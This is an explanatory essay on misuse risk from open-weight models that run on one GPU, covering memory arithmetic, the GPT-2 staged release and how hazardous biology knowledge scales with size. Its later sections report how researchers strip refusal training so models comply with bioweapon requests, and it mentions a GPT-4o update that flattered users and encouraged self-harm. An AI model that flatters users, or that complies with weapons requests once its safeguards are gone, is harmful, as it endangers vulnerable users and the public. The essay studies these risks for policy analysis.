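# Model Size and Misuse Risk: Is an Open-Weight Model That Runs on One GPU Safe to Release?

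## Model size and what runs on one GPU

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The best known are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The companies behind the strongest models mostly keep them on their own servers and sell access. Downloadable models are about four months behind, according to an estimate from the research group Epoch AI cited in *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, an AI Central column on AI infrastructure.

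Criminals and terrorists can download open-weight models as easily as anyone else, and people disagree about how much that matters. One view, the size argument, is that open models below some size add little misuse risk, while larger ones may add much. Another, the resources argument, is that the harm is limited by an attacker's money, equipment and skill rather than by the model. The size argument requires a cutoff, and a natural one is whether a model runs on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computation. Where that cutoff falls depends on how size is measured and which GPU is used.

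### Parameters, weights and open weights

A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers over a vast collection of examples until the model's output is close to what the developer wants. The whole set is commonly called the model's weights, and NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, treats "weights" and "parameters" as near-synonyms. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it computes the output from the input by multiplying and adding with its weights. The weights of a large model can take up several hundred gigabytes of storage, and those of the largest take up more than a thousand. Anyone with the weights, freely available software and enough hardware has a working copy of the model.

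Releasing a model's weights is not enough to make it open source. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The omission hardly matters for misuse, because running a model or adapting it to a new purpose requires only the weights.

### Why nobody can recall a release

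A developer can withdraw a closed model, but it can't take back weights it has published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases that show this difference. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people now download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. On the day of release, OpenAI acknowledged in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that once the weights are out, it can neither add safeguards to the copies nor revoke access to them.

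Taking the file off Hugging Face would stop new downloads there but would not affect the copies people already have. Some releases never depended on a central site. NTIA's example is Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI distributed over BitTorrent, a protocol in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another.

Monitoring fails for a similar reason. A company that serves a closed model receives every request, and it can check who its customers are, look for signs of abuse and close accounts. A downloaded model runs on a machine the user owns or rents, where the developer can't see how it is used. The developer can ship content filters with the weights, but the user can leave them switched off. Users can also remove the model's refusal training, which makes it decline harmful requests.

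NTIA notes that legal tools such as takedown requests depend partly on a model's size, since large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Copies persist whatever the model's size, but someone running a large model usually needs a hosting company, which a court or regulator can reach. A small model can run on a gaming computer without one. NTIA offers this as a judgement, without measurements to support it.

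### Three measures of size

Model size usually means the total parameter count, which is often part of the model's name. In a dense model, the older and simpler design, every parameter is used to produce every token, so the total describes both how much the model can store and how much computation it does per token.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which splits most of the network into parallel sub-networks called "experts" and adds a small router that picks a few of them for each token. In gpt-oss-120b, each such layer has 128 experts and the router picks 4. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. By OpenAI's count, gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters in total and 5.1 billion active ones, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion in total and 3.6 billion active. The ratio varies considerably between designs. *Transformer-Based Language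 Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) puts Mixtral at 47 billion in total and about 13 billion active. At the top of the range, the model card for *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in total and 104 billion active, with 16 of 896 experts selected for each token.

Training compute is a different kind of quantity. It counts the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the developer spent on making the model, and a standard estimate is

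training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens.

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. For a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count. The estimate covers the main training run but not later stages in which the model generates its own text while training on problems.

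These measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, describes a dense model with 30.7 billion parameters. That is about a quarter of the total for gpt-oss-120b. If both models had trained on, for illustration, 10 trillion tokens, the formula would give 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Gemma model and 3.1 × 10²³ for gpt-oss-120b, so the model with fewer parameters would have taken about six times the compute. A legal limit on FLOP can therefore cover different models than a limit on parameters.

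Measures of size disagree even within one model family. Gpt-oss-120b has 5.6 times as many total parameters as gpt-oss-20b but only 1.4 times as many active parameters. OpenAI used 2.1 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s, a data-centre chip, to train the larger model, almost ten times as many as for the smaller one. The difference in active parameters explains little of that gap. Most of it presumably comes from a longer training run, though OpenAI says only that the training data contained trillions of tokens.

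### The memory rule

Whether a model fits on a GPU depends on total parameters and on how many bits each one takes up:

memory for the weights in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Multiplying a model's parameters in billions by the bytes per parameter gives its size in gigabytes (GB). Developers have long released models at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Quantization stores the parameters in fewer bits, which somewhat reduces accuracy, and 4 bits is now common. OpenAI and Moonshot AI both use the MXFP4 format, which takes 4.25 bits per parameter.

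| Model | Total parameters | Bits per parameter | Weights by the rule | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 4.25 | 11.1 GB | 13.7 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 4.25 | 62.1 GB | 65.3 GB |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30.7 billion | 16 | 61.4 GB | 69.9 GB |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30.7 billion | 4 | 15.4 GB | 17.5 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4.25 | about 1,490 GB | none given |

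The rule gives slightly low figures for the two OpenAI models because OpenAI quantized only the experts, which hold over 90 per cent of the parameters. Counting the remaining parameters at 16 bits gives 13.8 GB for gpt-oss-20b and 65.2 GB for gpt-oss-120b, almost exactly the size of the files. For Gemma, Google adds an allowance for loading overhead. These differences don't change which GPU is needed. OpenAI states that gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80 GB GPU and that gpt-oss-20b runs on systems with as little as 16 GB. Without quantization, gpt-oss-120b would take 234 GB and need three 80 GB GPUs.

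Quantization has just as large an effect on Gemma 4 31B, which needs a data-centre card at 16 bits but has weights that fit on a gaming card at 4 bits. Google warns that lower precision generally means lower capability, but it also publishes versions trained with quantization in mind, which it says perform nearly the same as the originals. OpenAI and Moonshot AI also built quantization into the later stages of training. The 4-bit version of their models is the official release, so a user who wants to save memory gives up nothing by choosing it.

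Besides its weights, a model needs memory for its key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far and grows with the length of the text. Estimates of the total memory needed differ enough to matter near a card's limit. ApX's *Gemma 4 31B*, an online hardware calculator, puts the 4-bit model at 24.3 GB for a context of about 8,000 tokens: 14.3 GB of weights, 7.5 GB of cache and 2.5 GB for the software. That is slightly too much for a 24 GB card. LM Studio's *gemma-4-31b*, the listing in a popular program for running models at home, gives a minimum of 19 GB. ApX's cache figure is probably too high, because the calculator appears to assume that every layer stores results for every token, whereas Google DeepMind describes a design in which some layers use only the last 1,024 tokens. By either estimate, a dense model of about 31 billion parameters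 is near the limit of a 24 GB card, and a long document could require more memory than the card has.

### How big is "one GPU"?

GPU memory varies by a factor of nearly twenty. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a consumer card, has 24 GB. The data-centre cards OpenAI intended for gpt-oss-120b have 80 GB. AMD's Instinct MI455X, launched in 2026, has 432 GB, which AMD calls industry-leading. The memory rule, applied in reverse, gives the largest model each card can hold at 4 bits. The third column assumes that the weights fill the card completely, which no working system could do, and the last assumes that a fifth of the memory is kept free.

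| GPU | Memory | Largest model at 4 bits | With a fifth of memory free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer card (RTX 4090) | 24 GB | 48 billion parameters | 38 billion |
| Data-centre card | 80 GB | 160 billion | 128 billion |
| AMD Instinct MI455X | 432 GB | 864 billion | 691 billion |

So a model that runs on one GPU can have 30 billion parameters or 700 billion, though few people who think of such models as harmless have the larger size in mind. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is near the upper end. AI Central lists it at 744 billion parameters and counts it among frontier-class open models. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take 372 GB and leave 60 GB of an MI455X for working memory.

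The ceiling also rises as GPUs gain memory, even if the models don't change. AMD's previous card, the MI355X, had 288 GB, enough for 576 billion parameters at 4 bits. According to AMD's white paper on the new architecture, memory grew by 50% in one generation. A safety rule that allowed any model that "fits on one GPU" would therefore have allowed models 50% larger.

The MI455X arguably doesn't belong in this comparison. AMD designed it specifically for Helios, a rack that joins 72 of them, so anyone who uses one is in practice using part of a data centre. "One GPU" usually suggests hardware that a private person can buy and keep at home, and the 24 GB row is the relevant one for that meaning. A claim about one-GPU models is much clearer if it names the card and the precision.

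### Fitting in memory and running at a useful speed

A model that fits on one GPU may still be slow. Its speed depends more on active parameters than on total parameters, because the GPU must read every active weight from memory to produce each token. For a single user, this reading is normally the bottleneck, so memory bandwidth divided by the size of the active weights gives a rough upper limit on tokens per second.

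An RTX 4090 reads roughly 1,000 GB per second from its memory. To run Gemma 4 31B at 4 bits, it has to read 15.4 GB for each token, which limits it to about 65 tokens per second. Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model in the same family, has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them (1.9 GB at 4 bits) for each token, so its limit is about 530 tokens per second. Actual speeds are lower, but the comparison is consistent with Google DeepMind's statement that the 26B model runs almost as fast as one with 4 billion parameters. The mixture-of-experts design doesn't save memory, because the router may select any of the experts for the next token, so all of them have to be loaded.

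Nearly any model can also run on one GPU if software keeps part of it in the computer's ordinary memory or on disk and fetches pieces as the GPU needs them, but it may be very slow. Kimi K3 has about 55 GB of active weights. If a computer had to fetch all of them from a disk that delivers 5 GB per second, each token would take 11 seconds and an answer of a thousand tokens about three hours. Current models also write at length before they answer. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b used more than 20,000 tokens per problem on average on AIME, a mathematics competition. That much text takes five minutes at 65 tokens per second. At 11 seconds per token it takes two and a half days, which is too slow for most tasks that need many attempts.

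Holding Kimi K3 entirely in GPU memory would take at least 19 GPUs with 80 GB each, or four of AMD's largest. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more accelerators in one tightly connected system for efficiency. That matters most to a company serving many users at once, and a single user willing to wait could manage with fewer. But even the minimum is data-centre equipment that costs many times as much as a gaming card.

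## The two arguments, premise by premise

The size argument and the resources argument both imply that publishing a model small enough to run on a single GPU adds little harm. Only the size argument implies that large models pose a much greater risk.

The choice between the two arguments matters for small models too, because small models keep improving. If a one-GPU model is harmless only because it is weak, a better model of the same size may be harmful. Improvement adds less risk if the model is harmless because attackers lack a laboratory.

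### The size argument

1. The abilities that severe harm requires grow with a model's size.
2. One-GPU models are below the level required and will stay below it.
3. Attackers can already get the help these models offer from somewhere else.

So releasing a one-GPU model adds little to what attackers can do.

Severe harm here means something like mass casualties or the failure of essential infrastructure. A small model can write a scam email, so for fraud and spam the conclusion depends entirely on the claim that scammers have other tools just as good.

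The boldest premise is the forecast that small models will stay below the required capability level. To release one model, a developer only has to be confident that users won't raise it to that level by retraining it or giving it better tools. A rule that exempts every one-GPU model also relies on the forecast holding for all later models of that size. Anthropic avoided relying on it in 2026 by supporting "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities", a position with no size limit. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this position ambiguous in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

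The argument with a one-GPU cutoff is a reconstruction, but OpenAI published something close to it in 2019, while releasing its early language model GPT-2 in stages from the smallest version to the largest. In a May update to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and six colleagues explained why they were releasing the second-smallest version. They believed its misuse risk was "substantially lower than that of 1.5B", the largest version, and that training a similar system was "well within the reach of many actors already". These reasons correspond to the argument's claims about size and about availability elsewhere. Brundage and his colleagues did not predict that small models would stay weak, and they hoped to publish the larger ones eventually.

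In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri of RAND, an American research institute, rejects the forecast. He argues that abilities once confined to the largest systems are moving into models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, roughly what a 24 GB gaming card can hold at 4 bits per parameter. He estimated how much computation a small model would need to produce the text, audio and pictures required for past campaigns of disinformation, targeted scam messages, voice cloning and faked images. Ten older data-centre GPUs, which he says cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, were enough for even the highest estimate.

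Puri used a simulation to measure hardware needs and assumed that models of this size do the work well enough, which he admits nobody has fully proved. His cases are fraud and propaganda, so they provide little evidence about mass-casualty attacks. He also concedes that someone with a model's design for a virus would still need a laboratory to make it, which helps the other side's argument.

### The resources argument

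1. An attack requires several inputs, such as money, equipment, skill and access to a target.
2. A model supplies only some of them.
3. The others run out first.

So the size of the model makes little difference to the harm.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, defended a version of this in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. Claude Mythos is an Anthropic model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and in 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. Some people feared what would happen once an open-weight model matched it. Lambert replied that, besides the weights, an attacker would need a harness (the software that gives a model tools and a sequence of tasks) and enough hardware, which he guesses would cost about $10,000 a day. Many more people can download the weights than can pay for that. He accepts that such a model would strengthen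 the best attackers, but "it won't be handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

Lambert's reply depends on the model's size. The hardware is expensive because the model is huge, so an equally capable model that ran on one GPU would lack the protection that this cost provides. He also acknowledges that cyberattacks may turn out to be a reason not to publish models above some level of ability.

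EHO Musings' *Open vs. Closed Weights* (2026), an unsigned newsletter post, goes further. It lists tools, authority, connectivity, persistence and scale alongside the model's reasoning, and calls the weights a very small part of the risk. The list came from a chat with an AI model, and no measurements support it. The post also calls capable models the source of the hazard, which is hard to reconcile with its claim about the weights.

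The history of bioterrorism gives the resources argument better support. Alexander points out that on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents, the median number of deaths in attacks by non-state groups is zero. Most people who attempted these attacks were bad at it. But nearly all of that history predates capable language models, so it doesn't show whether a model would now supply what those attackers lacked. If they lacked skill, and a model can replace skill, the resources argument can no longer rely on attackers running out of something else first.

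### Three invented attackers

A binding constraint is the one input that an attack needs more of to succeed, so more of any other input would change nothing. The following example is invented, including its attackers and scores.

Suppose an attack succeeds only if all three of these conditions hold:

model ability ≥ 6, money ≥ 4, skill ≥ 7.

A small open model has an ability of 4, and a large one has 8. The last column of the table assumes that the large model also adds 2 points to its user's skill.

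| Attacker | Money | Skill | Small model | Large model | Large model that adds skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | 2 | fails | fails | fails |
| Fraud gang | 6 | 5 | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Expert team | 9 | 9 | fails | succeeds | succeeds |

Nobody succeeds with the small model, because its ability of 4 is below the 6 required. The expert team succeeds with the large model. Model ability was the limiting factor for this team, so the size argument is correct in its case.

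By contrast, with the large model the fraud gang has enough money and model ability, but its skill is 2 points short. Even a model with an ability of 100 would make no difference if it supplied only ability, so the resources argument is right in this case. The amateur lacks both money and skill, and supplying only one of them would not help.

If the model adds 2 points of skill, for example by explaining steps or catching mistakes, the gang reaches 7 and succeeds, while the amateur reaches only 4. Even if the model supplied all the skill the attack required, the amateur would still lack the money, with only 1 of the 4 points needed.

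Skill might also replace model ability. The expert team has 2 points more skill than it needs. If its members could do by hand what the small model can't, their spare 2 points and the model's 4 would add up to the 6 required. The team would then succeed with the small model, and releasing the large one would add nothing for them. If inputs can replace one another like this, no single model size is the danger threshold for every attacker. The danger depends on how much a given model improves a given person's chances, which researchers measure as uplift.

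### Why size pulls two ways

A larger model can do more, but fewer people can run it. Suppose running the large model in the illustration uses 3 points of money. The fraud gang then has 3 points left, one short of what the attack requires, so it fails again even though the model adds to its skill. The expert team has 6 left and still succeeds.

A simple formula puts the two effects together:

added harm = number of attackers × change in probability of success × damage per successful attack.

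The change is relative to what attackers could already do with existing tools, so policy researchers call the result marginal risk. With invented numbers again, suppose 10,000 would-be attackers can run a small model, and it raises each one's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. That adds 10 successful attacks. If only 50 of them can run a large model, but it raises each one's chance by 10 percentage points, it adds 5. If each success costs the victims $10,000, the small model adds $100,000 of harm and the large one adds $50,000. But if the large model enables attacks that cost $1 million each, it adds $5 million.

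So a small model can be worse for common crimes with modest damage, while a large one can be worse for rare and very destructive attacks. People who worry about fraud and people who worry about pandemics may disagree about open models only because they are assuming different amounts of damage.

The two arguments differ mainly on the change in probability. According to the resources argument, it is close to zero for models of any size because some other input is missing, while according to the size argument it is close to zero only for small models.

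The formula treats the number of attackers as fixed, though a model could also lead more people to try. Alexander expects AI to make bioterrorist attacks more frequent and deadlier. If a model doubled the number of attempts, the chance of success, and the damage per success, total harm would be eight times as high.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on text from 8 million web pages, in February 2019. The largest version could write a page or more of coherent prose, though it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. OpenAI released only the smallest version at first because of "concerns about malicious applications". These included misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing, all of which depend mainly on producing text cheaply.

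*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains why OpenAI released its models from smallest to largest. Larger models tended to write coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI expected them to be more useful to bad actors as well. Releasing the small ones first gave it time to see how people used them before it decided about the next. The process took nine months.

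| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 0.25 GB | none given |
| May | 355 million | 0.71 GB | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 1.5 GB | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 3.1 GB | 6.91 |

All four versions of GPT-2 are tiny by today's standards. The one that OpenAI held back longest has about a twentieth as many parameters as Gemma 4 31B, and seven copies of it would fit on one 24 GB gaming card. A rule that allowed the release of any model that runs on one GPU would have allowed all four.

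The credibility scores come from a survey by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, who asked people to rate news stories that the models had written. The score rose by 0.65 from the 355-million-parameter version to the 774-million one, but by only 0.19 from there to the largest. OpenAI cited that small last increase as a reason for publishing the full model. The larger models made fewer factual errors, but readers often explained errors away, so greater accuracy did little for credibility.

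Size made more difference to detection. A simple program for telling GPT-2's output from human writing was right 88% of the time for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, where guessing would have scored 50%. That supports the claim that harmful abilities grow with size, at least for evading detection and over this narrow range of sizes.

OpenAI also looked for misuse. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential attackers into three groups by skill and resources: amateurs, people with moderate programming skills who could build something like a spam tool, and highly skilled teams, such as state-sponsored ones. They watched public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns, and found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was building anything. The people talking mostly understood little about machine learning and seemed to have neither the resources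 nor the plans to act. Much of the talk followed the press coverage, and the talk had declined by mid-May.

This is evidence for the resources argument, but forums only show what amateurs are doing. They miss state-sponsored groups, which don't plan in public and which OpenAI thought were the most likely to have both the resources and the motive to misuse the model. OpenAI also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

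One partner, the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre, showed that misuse was at least possible. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and the resulting models produced propaganda consistent with each ideology. They didn't show that such propaganda would recruit anyone, or that extremists were short of it.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. A student at the Technical University of Munich had planned to publish one too but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. By November, OpenAI accepted that holding back the largest version would not stop a determined group.

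This episode is consistent with both arguments. OpenAI found that it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages out of GPT-2 without human supervision, and it expected misuse to become more likely as models became more reliable. That suggests GPT-2 was too weak. But the people on the forums also lacked the skill to use it, and Lambert says in retrospect that disinformation "had different bottlenecks". Because the model was weak and the users were unskilled, nobody could tell which was preventing misuse. Solaiman and colleagues expected the skill barrier to fall, because easier tools would let less capable people use the same models.

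### How people judge the decision now

Opinion on GPT-2's staged release was divided from the start. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, an industry and non-profit group, told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that it was "a useful experiment". Other researchers said the replications had made it pointless. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought it did little good because the work was easy to copy, but thought it might set a useful precedent. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, a 2026 article that quotes her, says the feared harms never appeared, probably in part because alternatives were already available.

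According to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), by 2024 anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for about $20. At that price, nobody can control access to such a model by withholding the weights. This also strengthens the case that releasing one now would add almost nothing, though it doesn't settle whether the same was true in February 2019, when far fewer people could build one.

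In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the GPT-2 decision as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power, and attributed it to the company's old belief that very powerful AI would arrive in a sudden jump. Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, disputed this. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that he said no part of the decision had depended on that belief. He added that OpenAI had released the model step by step and shared what it learned, and that many security experts had thanked it. He was more worried about the lesson OpenAI was drawing, that a developer should keep releasing models unless it has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

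Brundage is right that the lack of harm afterwards doesn't show the caution was foolish. OpenAI didn't know in February how convincing readers would find the text or how quickly others would copy the model, and it used the nine months to find out. But the delay could protect people only while the larger versions stayed private and nobody else had built an equivalent. That protection can end quickly. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

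In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees that withholding GPT-2 was a mistake. He worries that people will remember only that OpenAI looked silly, not why it was wrong, and will then respond too late to a model that really is dangerous. Clark (2024) expresses second thoughts in *Import AI 375*, where he says the 2019 team made "some very confident claims" about safety and policy. He compares predicting AI risks to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still lose money because they were wrong about when.

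## Which harmful abilities grow with model size

The size argument rests on the premise that the abilities needed for severe harm grow with model size. Researchers can check this by giving the same test to models of different sizes, and the results vary by ability. Recall of obscure facts keeps improving up to models with more than a trillion parameters. Scores on a biology test used as a stand-in for weapons knowledge also rise with size, but mostly among models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. Models with a few billion parameters or fewer are often enough for persuasion and faked media.

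### Why size should matter

The best-known regularity concerns loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that loss follows a power law, as long as training data doesn't run short:

loss ∝ (number of parameters)^−0.076.

Increasing a model's parameters tenfold cuts its loss by 16%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 16%, so size keeps helping, but each step takes far more parameters than the last. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in 2022 that a smaller model trained on more text can beat a larger one. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so we can't tell from a lower loss which abilities have improved.

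A more concrete reason to expect size to matter is that a model stores what it knows in its parameters, and each fact takes up space. Information is measured in bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. Storing the year a university was founded, out of about 500 possible years, takes about 9 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of factual knowledge a model can store per parameter. They trained models from scratch only on invented biographies of up to 20 million people, with details such as birth date, university and employer. Because they had made up the facts, they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

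Other experiments give different capacities per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which contains no patterns to learn, and found that they could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar experiment with random labels. The figure depends on the set-up, but in all three cases capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

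At 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, Gemma 4 31B could hold 61 billion bits and Kimi K3 could hold 5.6 trillion. For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. They also found that compressing a trained model to 4 bits per parameter reduced its capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter, which would leave Gemma with room for 21 billion bits. They tested only one compression method, and models built for 4 bits from the start may lose less. A model that fits on a gaming card therefore has room for the published literature on any single hazardous subject, though it may not have learned it.

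A model has limited capacity, so how much it learns about one subject depends on what else is in its training text. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Marking the useful text with a special token raised this to half. A small general-purpose model may fail to learn a specialist subject because other material takes up its capacity. Someone could avoid much of this problem by training a small model mainly on that subject.

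### Facts need room, and reasoning needs less

Real models show the same link between size and stored facts. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about facts that nobody could work out by reasoning, such as the founding years of journals and the specialities of little-known computer scientists. He tested 93 open-weight models on them, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score.

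The gain depended on how obscure the facts were. On the easiest of seven levels, ten times the parameters added only 7 points, because even small models answered most questions correctly. The same increase added 30 points on the fourth level and 2 on the hardest. A bigger model therefore helps most with moderately obscure facts, and much less with facts that are very common in the training text or almost absent from it.

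For stored knowledge, a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count is a better measure of size than its active parameter count. Among these models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly found that a model that used under 9% of its parameters for each token still stored over three-quarters as much as a dense model of the same total size.

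Bojie Li also compared older and newer models of the same size. The knowledge score rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require reasoning, models of a fixed size improved by about 2 points a month. His explanation is that reasoning is a method, which better training can fit into fewer parameters, while an arbitrary fact always needs its own space.

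If that is right, small size gives lasting protection only where an attacker needs obscure facts that he can't find elsewhere. A small model can get other facts from a search engine or a document it is given. Li's work is a single-author preprint from a company, and its questions are about bridges and universities. Nobody knows how much of the knowledge behind a serious attack resembles the facts those questions test.

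### A test of hazardous biology

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how dangerous knowledge varies with model size. It tests two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Models within a family share much of their design and training, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of size.

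The test was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a collection of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves and cover knowledge close to what a weapon would require. Each has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. If a model knows some share of the answers and guesses the rest, that share is

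corrected score = (score − 25) ÷ 75.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Biology score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.25 GB | 51% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.5 GB | 57% | 43% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.75 GB | 67% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 1.5 GB | 66% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 3.5 GB | 75% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4 GB | 73% | 64% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 16 GB | 81% | 75% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35 GB | 82% | 76% |
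| Qwen-2.5 72B | 36 GB | 84% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 203 GB | 85% | 80% |

Dombrowski and colleagues say the Llama scores rose from around 55% to around 85%. After the correction, they rose from 40% to 80%, or from 43% using the more exact starting figure in the table. With roughly 400 times as many parameters, the model could answer about twice as many of the questions.

Most of the increase came between 1 and 8 billion parameters, where Llama gained 16 points. It gained 9 more up to 70 billion and only 3 more up to 405 billion. Qwen-2.5 32B scored just 4 points below the largest Llama, and it fits on a 24 GB gaming card when compressed to 4 bits, though compression might lower its accuracy slightly. On this measure, scores do rise with model size, but mostly among models that fit on one GPU, which weakens the argument that such models are safe because they are small.

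The chemistry scores seem to support the argument better. Llama's score rose from 40% at 1 billion parameters to 73% at 405 billion, or from 20% to 64% after correcting for guessing. Qwen-2.5 32B scored 61%, 12 points below the largest Llama. Biology might show a similar gap with harder questions, since a test can't separate strong models once they all answer most of the questions correctly.

### What the test leaves out

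WMDP tests whether a model can pick the right answer from four, which is far less than making a weapon requires. It doesn't test whether a model can plan a project, notice that an experiment has gone wrong or explain a technique to someone who has never tried it. It also leaves out the person using the model. Dombrowski and colleagues say a better test would use realistic dangerous requests with answers checked by experts, but they know of no such public test and think publishing one could be dangerous. If models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in WMDP, the scores overstate the hazard.

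Multiple-choice tests can also understate the advantage of larger models. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers on medical questions. The larger models led by 8.7 points when the answer options were provided and by 13.4 points, about one and a half times as much, when the models had to produce the answers themselves. The ratio was about the same when open-weight models of known size replaced two closed ones, with leads of 7.2 and 10.9 points. These questions were about medicine, not weapons, but there is no obvious reason why the same thing wouldn't happen with WMDP.

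So the small differences at the top of the biology table may understate the differences in practical help, but it is hard to say by how much without testing people as they do the work.

### The gap between safe and unsafe versions

A model can score well on WMDP and still refuse harmful requests, so Dombrowski and colleagues also asked each model several hundred openly harmful questions about biological weapons and recorded how often it complied. They multiplied this rate by the WMDP score to get a rough measure of what they call effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the difference between this measure for the model as released and the same measure after they removed its safeguards.

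Dombrowski and colleagues used the same method to remove safeguards at every model size. Multiplying their published figures gives about 0.01 with safeguards and 0.33 without for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, and 0.03 and 0.68 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The gap doubled, from 0.32 to 0.65, and they conclude that larger models carry more risk once someone removes their safeguards.

The gap in compliance between a model as released and the same model with its safeguards removed does not always widen with size. Llama-3.3 70B complied with 18% of the biology requests as released, so its gap was smaller than that of the 8-billion-parameter model. The smallest Qwen models complied with about three-quarters of requests as released, which left little for safeguard removal to add. The gap therefore widens in the Qwen family partly because the larger models refuse more harmful requests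 as released.

The number without safeguards is more useful for judging an open-weight release, since any user can reach it. In the Qwen family it rose from 0.53 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.74 at 7 billion, and then only to 0.77 at 72 billion. On this measure, the 7-billion-parameter model, which would fit on a laptop, was nearly as hazardous as the 72-billion-parameter one.

Removing safeguards sometimes damaged small models more than large ones. With one method, the rated quality of answers to harmless trivia questions fell from 0.80 to 0.58 for the smallest Llama, but only from 0.97 to 0.92 for the largest. Another method left quality almost unchanged at every size where it could be applied, so an attacker won't necessarily end up with a worse model.

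### Scores of newer models

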